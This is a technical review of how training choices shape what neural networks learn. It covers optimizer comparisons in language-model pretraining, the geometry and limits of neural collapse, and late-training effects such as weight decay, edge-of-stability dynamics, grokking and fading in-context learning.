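Optimizers look much more alike in ordinary language-model pretraining. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion weights on web text, using six optimizers that included Adam and Muon. They compared the models' losses on thousands of batches of new text from the same source. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by close to 0.07 on every batch, so the same batches were hard for both models.

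The pattern was the same with the other optimizers, different learning rates, and moderate changes to the architecture. The training data mattered much more. Models trained on web text did not show this agreement with models trained on scientific papers or computer code, even when both used Adam.

This is good evidence that the choice among these optimizers has little effect on which ordinary text a model predicts poorly, but weak evidence about which rule the model learns, because a batch average can hide a large difference on rare inputs. Suppose two rules give different predictions on only one token in 10,000, and the models' losses on that token differ by 5. The batch average would change by only 0.0005, far less than the constant gap of 0.07.

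The agreement was also weaker when models trained on web text were tested on scientific papers and code, and it was absent on random tokens. The models' weights and internal activity became less similar as training went on, so the models had not converged to the same solution.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models with similar losses can differ on unfamiliar text. It examines a path through weight space between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. On text from the training source, the loss along the path stayed close to the average of the two endpoints' losses. On text from other sources, it fell below the endpoints' average, so the loss on text from the training source could not be used to tell how well the models in between would do on other text.

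## What neural collapse shows and does not show

Neural collapse concerns a network's last-layer features, the list of numbers the network computes for each input just before the final linear classifier. Late in training, the features of very different image classifiers settle into the same simple arrangement. This arrangement is a poor predictor of which rule a network has learned, because networks that use different rules can have exactly the same collapsed features on the training data.

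### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers, using three standard designs. Let h be the feature vector of an input, C the number of classes, and m_c the centred mean of class c, which is the average feature vector of its training examples minus the average over all classes. As training continued, four things happened together:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink to their mean, so the within-class covariance Σ_W goes to zero.
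- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the centred means approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- NC3, self-duality: the final classifier's weights w_c become proportional to m_c, with the same constant for every class.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the network's answer becomes the class whose mean is closest to h.

With three classes, the cosine between any two means is −1/2, an angle of 120°, so the means form an equilateral triangle such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the classifier's weights are these same vectors, a collapsed example of the first class scores 1 for its own class and −0.5 for each of the others. With four classes, the means form a regular tetrahedron. In general, the shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

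The last two properties follow from the first two. Papyan and colleagues prove that once the features have collapsed to a simplex, the largest-margin linear classifier has weights proportional to the class means. Such a classifier also picks the nearest mean, because the squared distance from h, centred in the same way, to m_c is ‖h‖² − 2h·m_c + ‖m_c‖². Only the middle term differs between classes when the means have equal lengths.

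Collapse is a matter of degree. Its signs appear before the terminal phase, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out, and gradually strengthen.

### Why this arrangement is optimal

The usual explanation is the unconstrained-features model, which leaves out the earlier layers. It treats every training example's feature vector as a free variable, as if those layers could put it anywhere. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, writes the quantity to minimise as

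L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[exp(w_yᵢ·hᵢ) / Σ_c exp(w_c·hᵢ)] + (λ/2)(Σ_c‖w_c‖² + Σᵢ‖hᵢ‖²),

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The first part is cross-entropy, and the second is weight decay applied to the features as well as the classifier.

Suppose we fix the classifier. We can then choose each example's feature vector h separately to minimize that example's loss plus its penalty. Exactly one h does this, and it depends only on the label, so all examples of a class get the same feature vector.

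The angles come from a short calculation. For three vectors of length 1,

0 ≤ ‖u₁ + u₂ + u₃‖² = 3 + 2(cos₁₂ + cos₁₃ + cos₂₃),

so the three cosines cannot average less than −1/2. If one pair is more than 120° apart, some other pair must be closer than that, and cross-entropy penalises the closest wrong answer most. The best compromise is to put every pair at exactly 120°. The classifier's weights line up with the means because, for given lengths, w·h is largest when the two vectors point the same way. A full proof also has to show that equal lengths are best, and the features need at least C − 1 dimensions for the simplex to fit.

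This objective does not include the inputs, so its solution depends only on the labels. The candidate rules agree on all the training labels, so the model gives no basis for favouring one rule over another.

Unequal class sizes break the symmetry. When some classes are rare enough, their features shrink toward the origin and their classifier weights stop distinguishing them. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, say this "minority collapse" begins abruptly when the rare classes' share of the data falls below a critical level. They studied networks that learn new classes in stages and found that the simplex remained if old and new classes appeared equally often in every batch. In theory, milder imbalance distorts the simplex, so that the similarity between two classes depends on how common they are.

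### How to measure it, and a trap

To measure collapse, researchers run the training set through the network, record the last-layer features and compute the class means. Papyan and colleagues then calculate the following quantities, all of which are zero at full collapse:

| Property | Measurement |
|---|---|
| NC1 | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, the spread within classes relative to the spread between them |
| NC2 | Variation in the lengths of the centred means, variation in their cosines, and average distance of the cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
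| NC3 | Squared distance between the matrix of classifier weights and the matrix of centred means, after scaling both to length 1 |
| NC4 | Share of test examples on which the network disagrees with the nearest-mean rule |

Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which ignores directions in which the means don't vary.

Abrahao shows that the average cosine is an almost meaningless summary of NC2. Centred means always add up to zero, so the inequality in the calculation above becomes an equality. The average cosine is therefore exactly −1/(C − 1) for any centred means of equal length, whatever the network has learned.

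Suppose the centred means of four classes are (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). Two of the six pairwise cosines are 1 and four are −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a tetrahedron. But the first two classes have the same mean, and so do the last two. The standard deviation of the cosines distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.94 here and zero for a tetrahedron. Abrahao made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which treated an average of −0.10 across ten word categories (the ideal is −0.11) as evidence of a simplex. Random groupings of the same words did as well or better.

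### Two rules, one collapsed geometry

A construction by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, makes it easy to build two networks with different rules and identical collapse. They take any trained classifier and add layers that replace its features with a code for its answer, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the chosen class. We can do this to two networks that both classify red circles and blue squares perfectly, one by shape and the other by colour:

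| Input | Features in the shape network | Features in the colour network |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle (training) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square (training) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle (separating) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

On the training set, both networks have zero within-class spread. The centred class means are (½, −½) and (−½, ½), with a cosine of −1, as NC2 requires for two classes. A final classifier that uses these means as its weights satisfies NC3 and NC4. Every measurement of collapse is therefore the same for both networks, yet they classify every blue circle differently. The construction works for any number of classes, because centred codes of this kind always form a simplex.

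Ordinary training doesn't add such layers, so the example proves only that collapse does not determine the rule. Collapse could still accompany one kind of rule in practice. But Hui and colleagues found that collapse is mostly confined to the training set. They trained several standard architectures on five image datasets until the loss was close to zero. The spread within classes usually became very small on the training images, but in every case it stayed much larger on the test images. When they increased the number of CIFAR10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became more concentrated and the training features less so. They conclude that collapse is mainly an optimization phenomenon.

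Papyan and colleagues are more optimistic, because test accuracy tended to rise while their networks collapsed. It rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and network design between the first epoch with no training errors and the last epoch. But the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and on ImageNet, the largest dataset, two of the three designs lost accuracy (1.0 and 2.7 points). Hui and colleagues add that networks trained for less than one pass over the data don't collapse and can match the accuracy of networks that fit their training data perfectly. Neither result involves inputs on which two candidate rules disagree.

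### Collapse when the training data contain a shortcut

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, measured collapse in networks that had learned a shortcut. They trained on CIFAR10 images with visual corruption whose type matched the class in 95% of examples; the rest were exceptions. For about the first 60 epochs, the network learned the shortcut and the first three collapse measurements fell quickly. They then levelled off well above zero, although training continued to epoch 500 and the loss on the exceptions fell to zero. Accuracy on new exceptions stayed low. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR10 collapsed as expected.

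Stalled collapse might therefore be a useful warning that a network has learned a shortcut and memorised the exceptions. However, mislabelled images could presumably cause a similar stall, and the warning works only if the shortcut has exceptions. Wang and colleagues expect training to end in a perfect simplex when the shortcut is always right, although they don't test this. The unconstrained-features model predicts the same result, since it contains only the labels.

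They also used the simplex to steer training, by assigning one of its vectors to each shortcut value, such as each type of corruption. During training, the final classifier receives this fixed vector alongside the network's own features. Because the vector already identifies the shortcut value perfectly, the network gains less by learning the shortcut. An extra loss term encourages the classifier to read the shortcut from the fixed vector. At test time the vector is all zeros, so the classifier has to rely on the learned features.

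| Dataset (5% exceptions) | Ordinary training | With simplex vectors | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 74.2% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR10 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
| Faces, with gender as the shortcut | 78.9% | 94.0% | 87.4% |

The table gives accuracy on test sets in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Accuracy was much lower when random vectors replaced the simplex, so the geometry does seem to matter. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, the method works because the fixed vector already pushes the ordinary examples toward the right answer, which gives the exceptions relatively more effect on the learned features. Like the margin-control losses, the method therefore needs exceptions in the training data, and it also needs a shortcut label for every training image.

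### Transfer to new tasks

A collapsed feature vector holds no information except the class the network was trained to predict. Suppose a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR10 classes into two groups of five, and its features collapse to two points on both training images and new ones. Hui and colleagues point out that no classifier using those features could then exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes, because each point stands for five of them.

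A similar experiment with real networks first trained a network to tell animals from objects in eight of the classes, saving copies at different stages. Each copy was then trained further to recognise the eight classes separately. Copies with more collapse on the first task did worse on the second. The same happened when networks first learned to tell odd digits from even ones and were then trained to recognise individual digits.

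*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026) cites other work, by Galanti, György and Hutter, that links collapse to better transfer to new classes. The two findings may be compatible, since recognising a new class is a different task from splitting up an old one. Correcting a shortcut is probably more like the second task. Refitting the last layer on balanced data works only if the features still carry the information that the network ignored, and full collapse on new images would remove it.

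### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Collapse may be more useful for detecting inputs unlike anything in training. With C classes, the centred class means span only C − 1 directions. In networks that learned CIFAR100 in stages, Lanzillotta and colleagues measured how far the average feature vectors of classes outside the current training set extended into these directions. The result was close to zero for classes the network had not yet been trained on, and it dropped to near zero for old classes soon after they left the training set.

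The old classes were often still distinguishable in the remaining directions, even when the network's final layer misclassified them. Under the paper's theory, weight decay slowly erases this information by multiplying the mean of an absent class by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the mean halves about every 14,000 steps.

A detector based on these directions may not help much with the problem of two rules, though. A blue circle combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape. In both of the constructed networks above, its features exactly equal a class mean, so the detector would classify it as a normal training example.

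Such detectors also need careful checks. Abrahao built one for text that scored between 0.91 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stored distances for only about 500 common words and gave all other words a default value, so it mostly counted uncommon words. When Abrahao scored only the stored words, the score fell to between 0.36 and 0.45.

### What survives inside a collapsed class

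Even when the spread within a class is tiny, it may have a pattern. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto looked for one in networks with six hidden layers, trained on four image datasets. NC1 in the last hidden layer fell by a factor of at least 100. They split the images of each class in half, calculated how strongly every pair of units in that layer varied together in each half, and compared the results. By the end of training, the difference between the halves had grown to between 14 and 242 times its initial value.

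Part of this may be noise, because a correlation rescales even the smallest variation to full size. But different classes still differed from each other more than the two halves of one class did. Depending on the dataset, 24% to 56% of the layer's units had also stopped responding to a typical class, though most of these still responded to some other class. This explained some, but not all, of the differences between classes. Classes can therefore have quite unequal relations even when their means are equally far apart. These measurements used only training images and ordinary labels, so we don't know whether the leftover pattern depends on the rule the network learned.

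### Why language models do not collapse in this way

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect collapse, and language modelling breaks all of them:

- There should be at most one more class than the features have dimensions. Their dataset of children's stories has 29,233 different tokens, while their models' features have at most 1,024 dimensions.
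- The classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others.
- Similar inputs should have the same label. Over half of the sequences in their dataset begin with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma.
- Training should continue well past zero error. Language models usually make only a few passes over their data.

The third condition alone rules out full collapse. A model computes the same feature vector every time it reads the same opening words. That vector belongs to the comma class in some examples and to other classes in the rest, so these classes cannot each shrink to a separate point.

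Wu and Papyan found partial collapse in 230 small models, and it generally increased with model size and training time. They also trained 21 copies of one model that differed only in the order of the data. Copies whose answers agreed more often with the nearest-mean rule had lower loss on new stories. This agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in loss, while the spread within classes accounted for 19%. Two candidate rules can perform equally well on ordinary data, so this link to loss doesn't show which rule a model learned.

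The trend with size is less certain. Abrahao had earlier reported that the spread within classes improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in one family, using a measure that divides by the fourth power of the distance between class means. A factor of 64 in that improvement came from the larger models' longer feature vectors. Wu and Papyan divide by the same fourth power, so their trend may be partly an artefact too. Their 21 copies were all the same size, so the problem does not affect the comparison among them.

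To avoid it, Abrahao split the total variance of the features into shares. The study covered 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and grouped the tokens into ten categories. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance came from differences between contexts that led to the same next token. That share was 69% in GPT-2 XL, whose category means nearly all lie along one line. Differences between tokens in the same category contributed 4–13%, and differences between categories 4–12% (28% in GPT-2 XL). The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models are simply closer to full collapse.

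Abrahao argues that the remaining spread stores information about the context. Suppose a category contains just two tokens, and the model has to use the context to choose between them. If all contexts produced the same features, the model would have to give the same odds every time. For this case, Abrahao proves that

D ≥ 16q(1 − q)I / R²,

where D is the average squared distance of the features from their mean, q is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' classifier weights. If the context gives no information, the features can collapse. If the two tokens are equally likely overall and the context almost settles the choice, I is close to 0.69 and D must be at least about 2.8/R².

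A version of this bound for the difference between two tokens' scores held in all 286 pairs that Abrahao measured, but the typical variance was 21 times the minimum the bound allows. The theorem therefore explains why some spread must remain, but not why there is so much. Across categories, the information tracked the spread between token means, which is one of the smaller shares of the total spread, and not the total itself.

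### Structure that appears before collapse

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reports that networks can pass through a more meaningful arrangement on the way to the simplex. In the first experiment, small transformers read an identification number, a shade (such as dark red) and a shape variant (such as small circle). They had to output one of eight labels, each combining a colour and a shape. In a simplex, the red-circle label is as far from red square as from blue star.

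Around epoch 30, labels that shared a colour or a shape had similar features, although the loss did not reward this. By epoch 10,000, the similarity had weakened and the largest networks had moved toward the simplex. The early structure was also clearest in the largest networks, so a lack of room in the feature space cannot explain it. Two more complex artificial languages produced a similar pattern, although in one the narrower networks kept much of the early structure.

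Zhao and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model that adds up a vector for each input token and scales the sum to length 1. They proved that, under certain starting conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves the features toward the shared colours and shapes. They also proved that the solution with the lowest loss is a simplex. Without the scaling, the model ends with the early arrangement. Whether the structure lasts can therefore depend on a small design detail.

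In real language models, the share of variance between categories seems to recover partly after an early fall. Abrahao measured it in the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. It peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 steps, fell to about 6%, and then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six sizes studied. In OLMo-2, a model from another family, it fell from 20% to 8%, rose to 12%, and then slipped to 11%. The difference from Zhao and colleagues' results may arise because their networks saw the same few hundred or few thousand examples for thousands of epochs, while language models see most of their text only once or a few times.

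A researcher who wants to know whether a network represents shape, colour or both would have learned more from the features at epoch 30 than from the collapsed ones. But the labels in this experiment required both shape and colour, so the networks could not rely on only one. It remains to be tested whether early structure of this kind predicts which one a network relies on when either would be enough.

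## Changes that continue after training error reaches zero

Late training can rearrange a network's features and can also replace the rule it has learned with another. Weight decay, gradient noise and large steps can each move a network between solutions that fit the training data, but at different speeds. How long to train therefore depends on which of them is active.

### Perfect fits differ in length and in sharpness

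In the earlier network, each feature passes through its own pair of weights, so the score is u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, with shape recorded as ±1 and colour as ±3. If the loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label, the fit is perfect only when u₁v₁ + 3u₂v₂ = 1, and infinitely many weight settings satisfy this.

These settings differ in the length of the weight vector and in sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For a perfect fit in this network, it equals u₁² + v₁² + 9(u₂² + v₂²). The table gives the smallest possible values for three ways of dividing the score between the features.

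| Source of the score | Squared length | Sharpness | Score for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Half each | 1.33 | 4 | +0.83 |
| Colour alone | 0.67 | 6 | −0.33 |

The solution with the smallest weights uses colour alone and the flattest uses shape alone, so they give the pale blue circle different labels. A strong feature needs only small weights, but a small change in those weights changes the score a lot. Small weights and flatness therefore favour different rules here, although people sometimes treat them as two descriptions of the same simple solution.

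### Weight decay shortens the weights

With step size η and weight decay λ, the decay shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ at each step. This lowers the scores slightly, and the loss gradient raises them again. The gradient is three times as large for the colour weights, so they grow while the shape weights shrink.

Suppose the network initially uses only shape, apart from colour weights of 0.01, and that η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. Colour supplies half of the score after about 47,000 steps, and the network classifies the pale blue circle as a square after about 69,000. The training loss stays near or below one ten-millionth throughout, so watching the loss alone would not reveal these changes.

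This mechanism has a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 20,000 here. Halving either the step size η or the weight decay λ doubles the time it takes.

### Gradient noise moves the weights toward flatter solutions

Random noise can push the weights in a consistent direction. The perfect fits can be pictured as the floor of a valley, where s is the position along the floor, x is the distance from it, and h(s) is the steepness of the walls. The loss is then ½h(s)x², and its slope along the valley is ½h′(s)x², which is zero on the floor and has the same sign on both sides of it. Noise keeps knocking the weights to one side or the other, and although these displacements average to zero, their squares do not. The weights therefore drift toward the part of the valley with gentler walls.

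Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain why the drift is slow. The typical value of x² is proportional to η, and each step multiplies the resulting slope by η again, so the drift per step is proportional to η². Moving a noticeable distance therefore takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or about 10,000 for η = 0.01 and a million for η = 0.001.

The noise also has to persist. With a squared loss, every example's gradient is zero at a perfect fit, so the differences between random batches disappear and ordinary stochastic gradient descent stops. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, therefore study training with fresh random errors added to the labels at every step. They prove that this training approaches a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on curvature. The penalty's strength is ησ²/B, where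 η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. Momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, multiplies this strength by ten at its usual setting of 0.9.

For small steps, the penalty is a quarter of the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Larger steps disproportionately penalise the directions with the highest curvature. If a direction's curvature is 1.9/η, close to the limit for stable training, its penalty is about three times what the small-step formula gives.

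Damian and colleagues tested this on ResNet18, a standard image network, starting from two poor solutions that already fitted all the CIFAR10 training images. One came from gradient descent on the whole dataset and had 76% test accuracy. The other had only 48%, because the researchers had made the network memorise random labels beforehand. They then trained from each solution with a 20% chance of flipping each label and no weight decay. Starting from the first solution, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary stochastic gradient descent from random weights. Starting from the second, it came within 1% of that accuracy. Test accuracy rose as the curvature fell. This shows that a network can leave a bad solution after it has fitted all the training data, although the experiment did not include two known candidate rules.

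Li, Wang and Arora extend the theory to other kinds of noise and apply it to networks much like the two-feature one. Suppose the right answer depends on only κ of d features. With label noise, the network can learn it from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, even from very large starting weights. Gradient descent without noise needs a number proportional to d if it stays close to its early, nearly linear behaviour. The noise effectively minimises a sum of the absolute feature weights, each multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. In the two-feature network, this sum is larger when the network relies on colour than when it relies on shape, so noise favours shape.

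The weights do not always stop drifting. Damian and colleagues give an example in which the noise from ordinary random batches moves the weights around a cycle forever.

### Large steps limit the sharpness

In a valley whose walls have curvature h, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With a curvature of 20 and a step size of 0.09, this factor is −0.8, so the weights jump from side to side and settle. With a step size of 0.11 it is −1.2, and each jump is larger than the last. The jumps grow whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η. In the two-feature network, gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 therefore cannot settle at a solution with sharpness above 4, so colour can supply at most half of the score.

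Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that real networks reach this limit, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons they could not explain. In one standard image network trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At ordinary step sizes, it rises to about 2/η and stays there, while the loss fluctuates but falls over time. In one network trained on 5,000 images with η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 200, the fluctuations grew for about 215 steps until the loss spiked, and then training recovered.

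The recovery has the same cause as the drift from noise. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the cycle in these steps:

1. The sharpness rises past 2/η, and the weights begin to swing across the valley.
2. The swings grow, which increases x² and so the push toward gentler walls.
3. The sharpness drops below 2/η.
4. The swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

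Averaging out the swings gives a smooth path, called a central flow, that accurately predicted the long-run loss curves of several networks. This analysis covers training on the full dataset at every step. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves for a simple function that training ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

Smaller steps raise the limit on sharpness. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps, the sharpness immediately began to rise and levelled off at the new limit. A training schedule that lowers the step size near the end could let the network move back toward sharper solutions. With random batches, the sharpness does not settle at one value, but larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

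### Grokking as a change of solution

In grokking, a network fits its training set early, does little better than guessing on new inputs for a long time, and then suddenly gets them right. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced grokking with addition modulo 97. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the possible pairs, with a step size η of 0.002 and a weight decay λ of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until roughly ten times as many steps, then jumped to 100%. With these settings, 1/(ηλ) is five million steps, so the delay is about as long as the weight-decay mechanism would suggest.

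Their theorem explains both the delay and the suddenness. It assumes a smooth homogeneous network whose starting weights are α times a fixed set of weights, with α large and every score initially zero. As in Moroshko and colleagues' networks, large weights need only a tiny turn to fit the data, so the network at first behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features, known as a kernel solution. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt). At around time

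t = (1/λ) log α,

the weights become too small for tiny turns to be enough, and the features have to change. The network then approaches a KKT point of the problem of finding the largest margin, or of finding the shortest perfect fit if it predicts numbers. For very large α, the network still has its early solution at 99% of this time and reaches the late one by 101%.

Without weight decay, a two-feature network with starting weights of 10 would take too many steps to reach the late solution in practice. With a weight decay of 0.001 and a step size of 0.1, the formula gives a transition at about 23,000 steps, so weight decay can make a solution that was only a theoretical limit reachable in practice.

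Lyu and colleagues give an example in which the two rules are easy to state. They trained a network on 5% of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table to predict the rest. The early solution puts zero in every missing entry, while the late one uses the table's simple structure. The network fitted the known entries in about ten steps but took about a million to recover the others. The formula gives 230,000 steps for these settings, which is the right order of magnitude at best.

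Training for longer helps only when the late solution is the one the developer wants. Another experiment used 32 generated training points that suited the early solution. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much more training its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The paper calls this "misgrokking".

### Why the general rule can win

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the change by comparing two mechanisms, or circuits, inside a network. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, which is close to having a large normalized margin. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, so the memorising circuit forms first and weight decay later shifts strength to the general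 one. In a simple simulation, the delay disappeared when both circuits learned equally fast, and the network never generalized when the general circuit was less efficient.

The theory also predicts when training should favour memorisation. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the dataset grows, because it has more examples to store, while the general circuit already handles each new example. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and found that the weights needed for memorising grew with the dataset, while those needed for the general rule did not.

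They then continued training networks that had learned the general rule, using only a small subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, and this threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. They call this drop "ungrokking". It is good evidence for the theory because they predicted it, and because the networks saw no new or contradictory examples that could have caused them to lose the rule.

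Close to the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture. Of 200 runs on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy, such as 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A researcher who stopped one of these runs during that period could easily mistake a temporary stage for the final rule.

Grokking also occurs without weight decay, although more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that the implicit bias of gradient descent has a similar effect. In Lyu and colleagues' addition task, networks without weight decay eventually generalised perfectly, but the change was gradual.

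### Collapse has its own clock

The features inside a network may also settle much later than its training loss. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck Through Neural Collapse Emergence* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) proves this for certain networks trained by gradient descent with a squared loss and weight decay. If η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, the loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/η. The spread of features within each class, relative to the size of the features, is guaranteed to become small after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). With a weight decay of 0.01, the second number is about 100 times the first, apart from logarithmic factors.

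The same order appeared in a four-layer network trained on handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size. The spread fell as test accuracy improved, not when the network first fitted the training set. Test accuracy had reached 88% by step 100,000. With stronger weight decay, the spread fell and test accuracy improved earlier.

Sakamoto and Sato suggest tracking this spread to decide whether more training would help. It may help distinguish memorisation from generalisation, because a network that has only memorised its examples scatters new ones widely. But like the other measures of collapse, it can't show whether the network has learned a rule based on shape or one based on colour.

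### In-context learning that fades

More training can also remove a flexible rule. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after seeing a sequence of eight labelled ones. Three of the eight came from the same class as the final image, and each class kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label of a matching image in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or store the labels of all 1,600 classes in its weights.

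To test whether a network was reading labels from the sequence, Singh and colleagues gave two classes the labels 0 and 1 at random in each test sequence. Only a network that reads the labels from the sequence can beat 50% on this test. Accuracy rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same setup stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and saw no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their networks for up to 50 million steps.

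Making the networks deeper did not prevent the decline. Making them wider slowed it, as did using data with more classes or a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes. Replacing the images with word representations from LLaMA, a family of language models, made the ability fade faster. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models themselves, and natural text has several of the properties that slowed the decline.

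Weight decay preserved the network's ability to copy labels from the sequence throughout training, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than storing the labels. Decay also helped when applied only to the image-processing layers or only to the feedforward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. At strengths above 0.0001, the ability faded again.

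It is less clear why the network gives up a rule that already works. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never picks out the matching image perfectly, so the network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by relying on it less. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the replacement is a hybrid. The network still uses the sequence to see which labels are present, but it chooses among them using the pairings it has stored. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from one to the other. This agrees with the original experiments, in which accuracy without any matching image in the sequence rose very slowly.

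### Why flatness is a weak guide to the rule

Networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness if their weights are scaled differently. The two-feature network can fit perfectly using shape alone, with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and a sharpness of 2. With u₁ = 10 and v₁ = 0.1, it gives the same answers, but its sharpness is 100. In any ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten also changes the sharpness without changing the answers. Comparing the sharpness of two networks therefore means little unless their weights are on comparable scales.

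With cross-entropy loss, a drop in sharpness late in training may only mean that the network has become more confident. For example, if a linear classifier has a margin of 4 on every training example, doubling its weights cuts the sharpness by a factor of about 50 without changing any predictions. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that sharpness usually drops at the end of training with cross-entropy because the margins grow.

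The evidence that flat solutions generalise better is also mixed. Damian and colleagues saw a strong correlation between curvature and test accuracy within their runs. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues do not claim that sharpness and generalisation are connected, and say they do not know whether sharp solutions differ in any important way from others. Among the BERT copies, sharpness was not the best predictor of reliance on the word-overlap shortcut. In the two-feature network, the flattest solution is the one that uses the weaker feature, so it would use colour if the developer had recorded shape as ±3 and colour as ±1.

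### How long to train, and what to change

A network usually learns part of the rule early in training. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that the weights of a linear classifier roughly align with the largest-margin direction long before they converge to it. The guarantee is loose. If the margin is 0.25 and examples have length at most 1, it allows an angle of around 60 degrees between the weights and that direction. Inputs with scores far from zero may get their final label early, while the labels of inputs near the boundary can change much later.

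Of the available controls, weight decay has the best-supported effect, since changing it moved the transition in every grokking experiment here and preserved in-context learning. But it is easy to use too much, and in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, too much decay eventually made training accuracy collapse. Weight decay also favours whichever rule needs the smallest weights, and in the parentheses task that rule varied with the network's depth.

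A developer can estimate the timescale in advance as 1/(ηλ), which is about 33,000 steps for AdamW with a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. A run much shorter than this will probably keep a good deal of its early solution. A run several times longer has time to change, although a large starting scale or a nearly absent feature can add to the delay.

Step size affects all three mechanisms, so it is a less precise tool. Raising it speeds up weight decay and the drift from noise, and lowers the limit on sharpness. In the two-feature network, these effects pull toward different rules, so the result would depend on the amounts of noise and decay.

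Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is designed to find flat solutions directly. At each step it finds the nearby weights with the highest loss and uses the gradient there to update the original weights. Near a perfect fit, this amounts to penalising sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) reports that switching to SAM for only the last few epochs gave nearly the same test performance and flatness as using it throughout. Switching late saves computation, because each SAM step needs two gradient calculations. The result also suggests that the last few epochs can determine how flat the solution is, regardless of earlier training, but it doesn't show that late SAM changes which rule a network applies to separating inputs.

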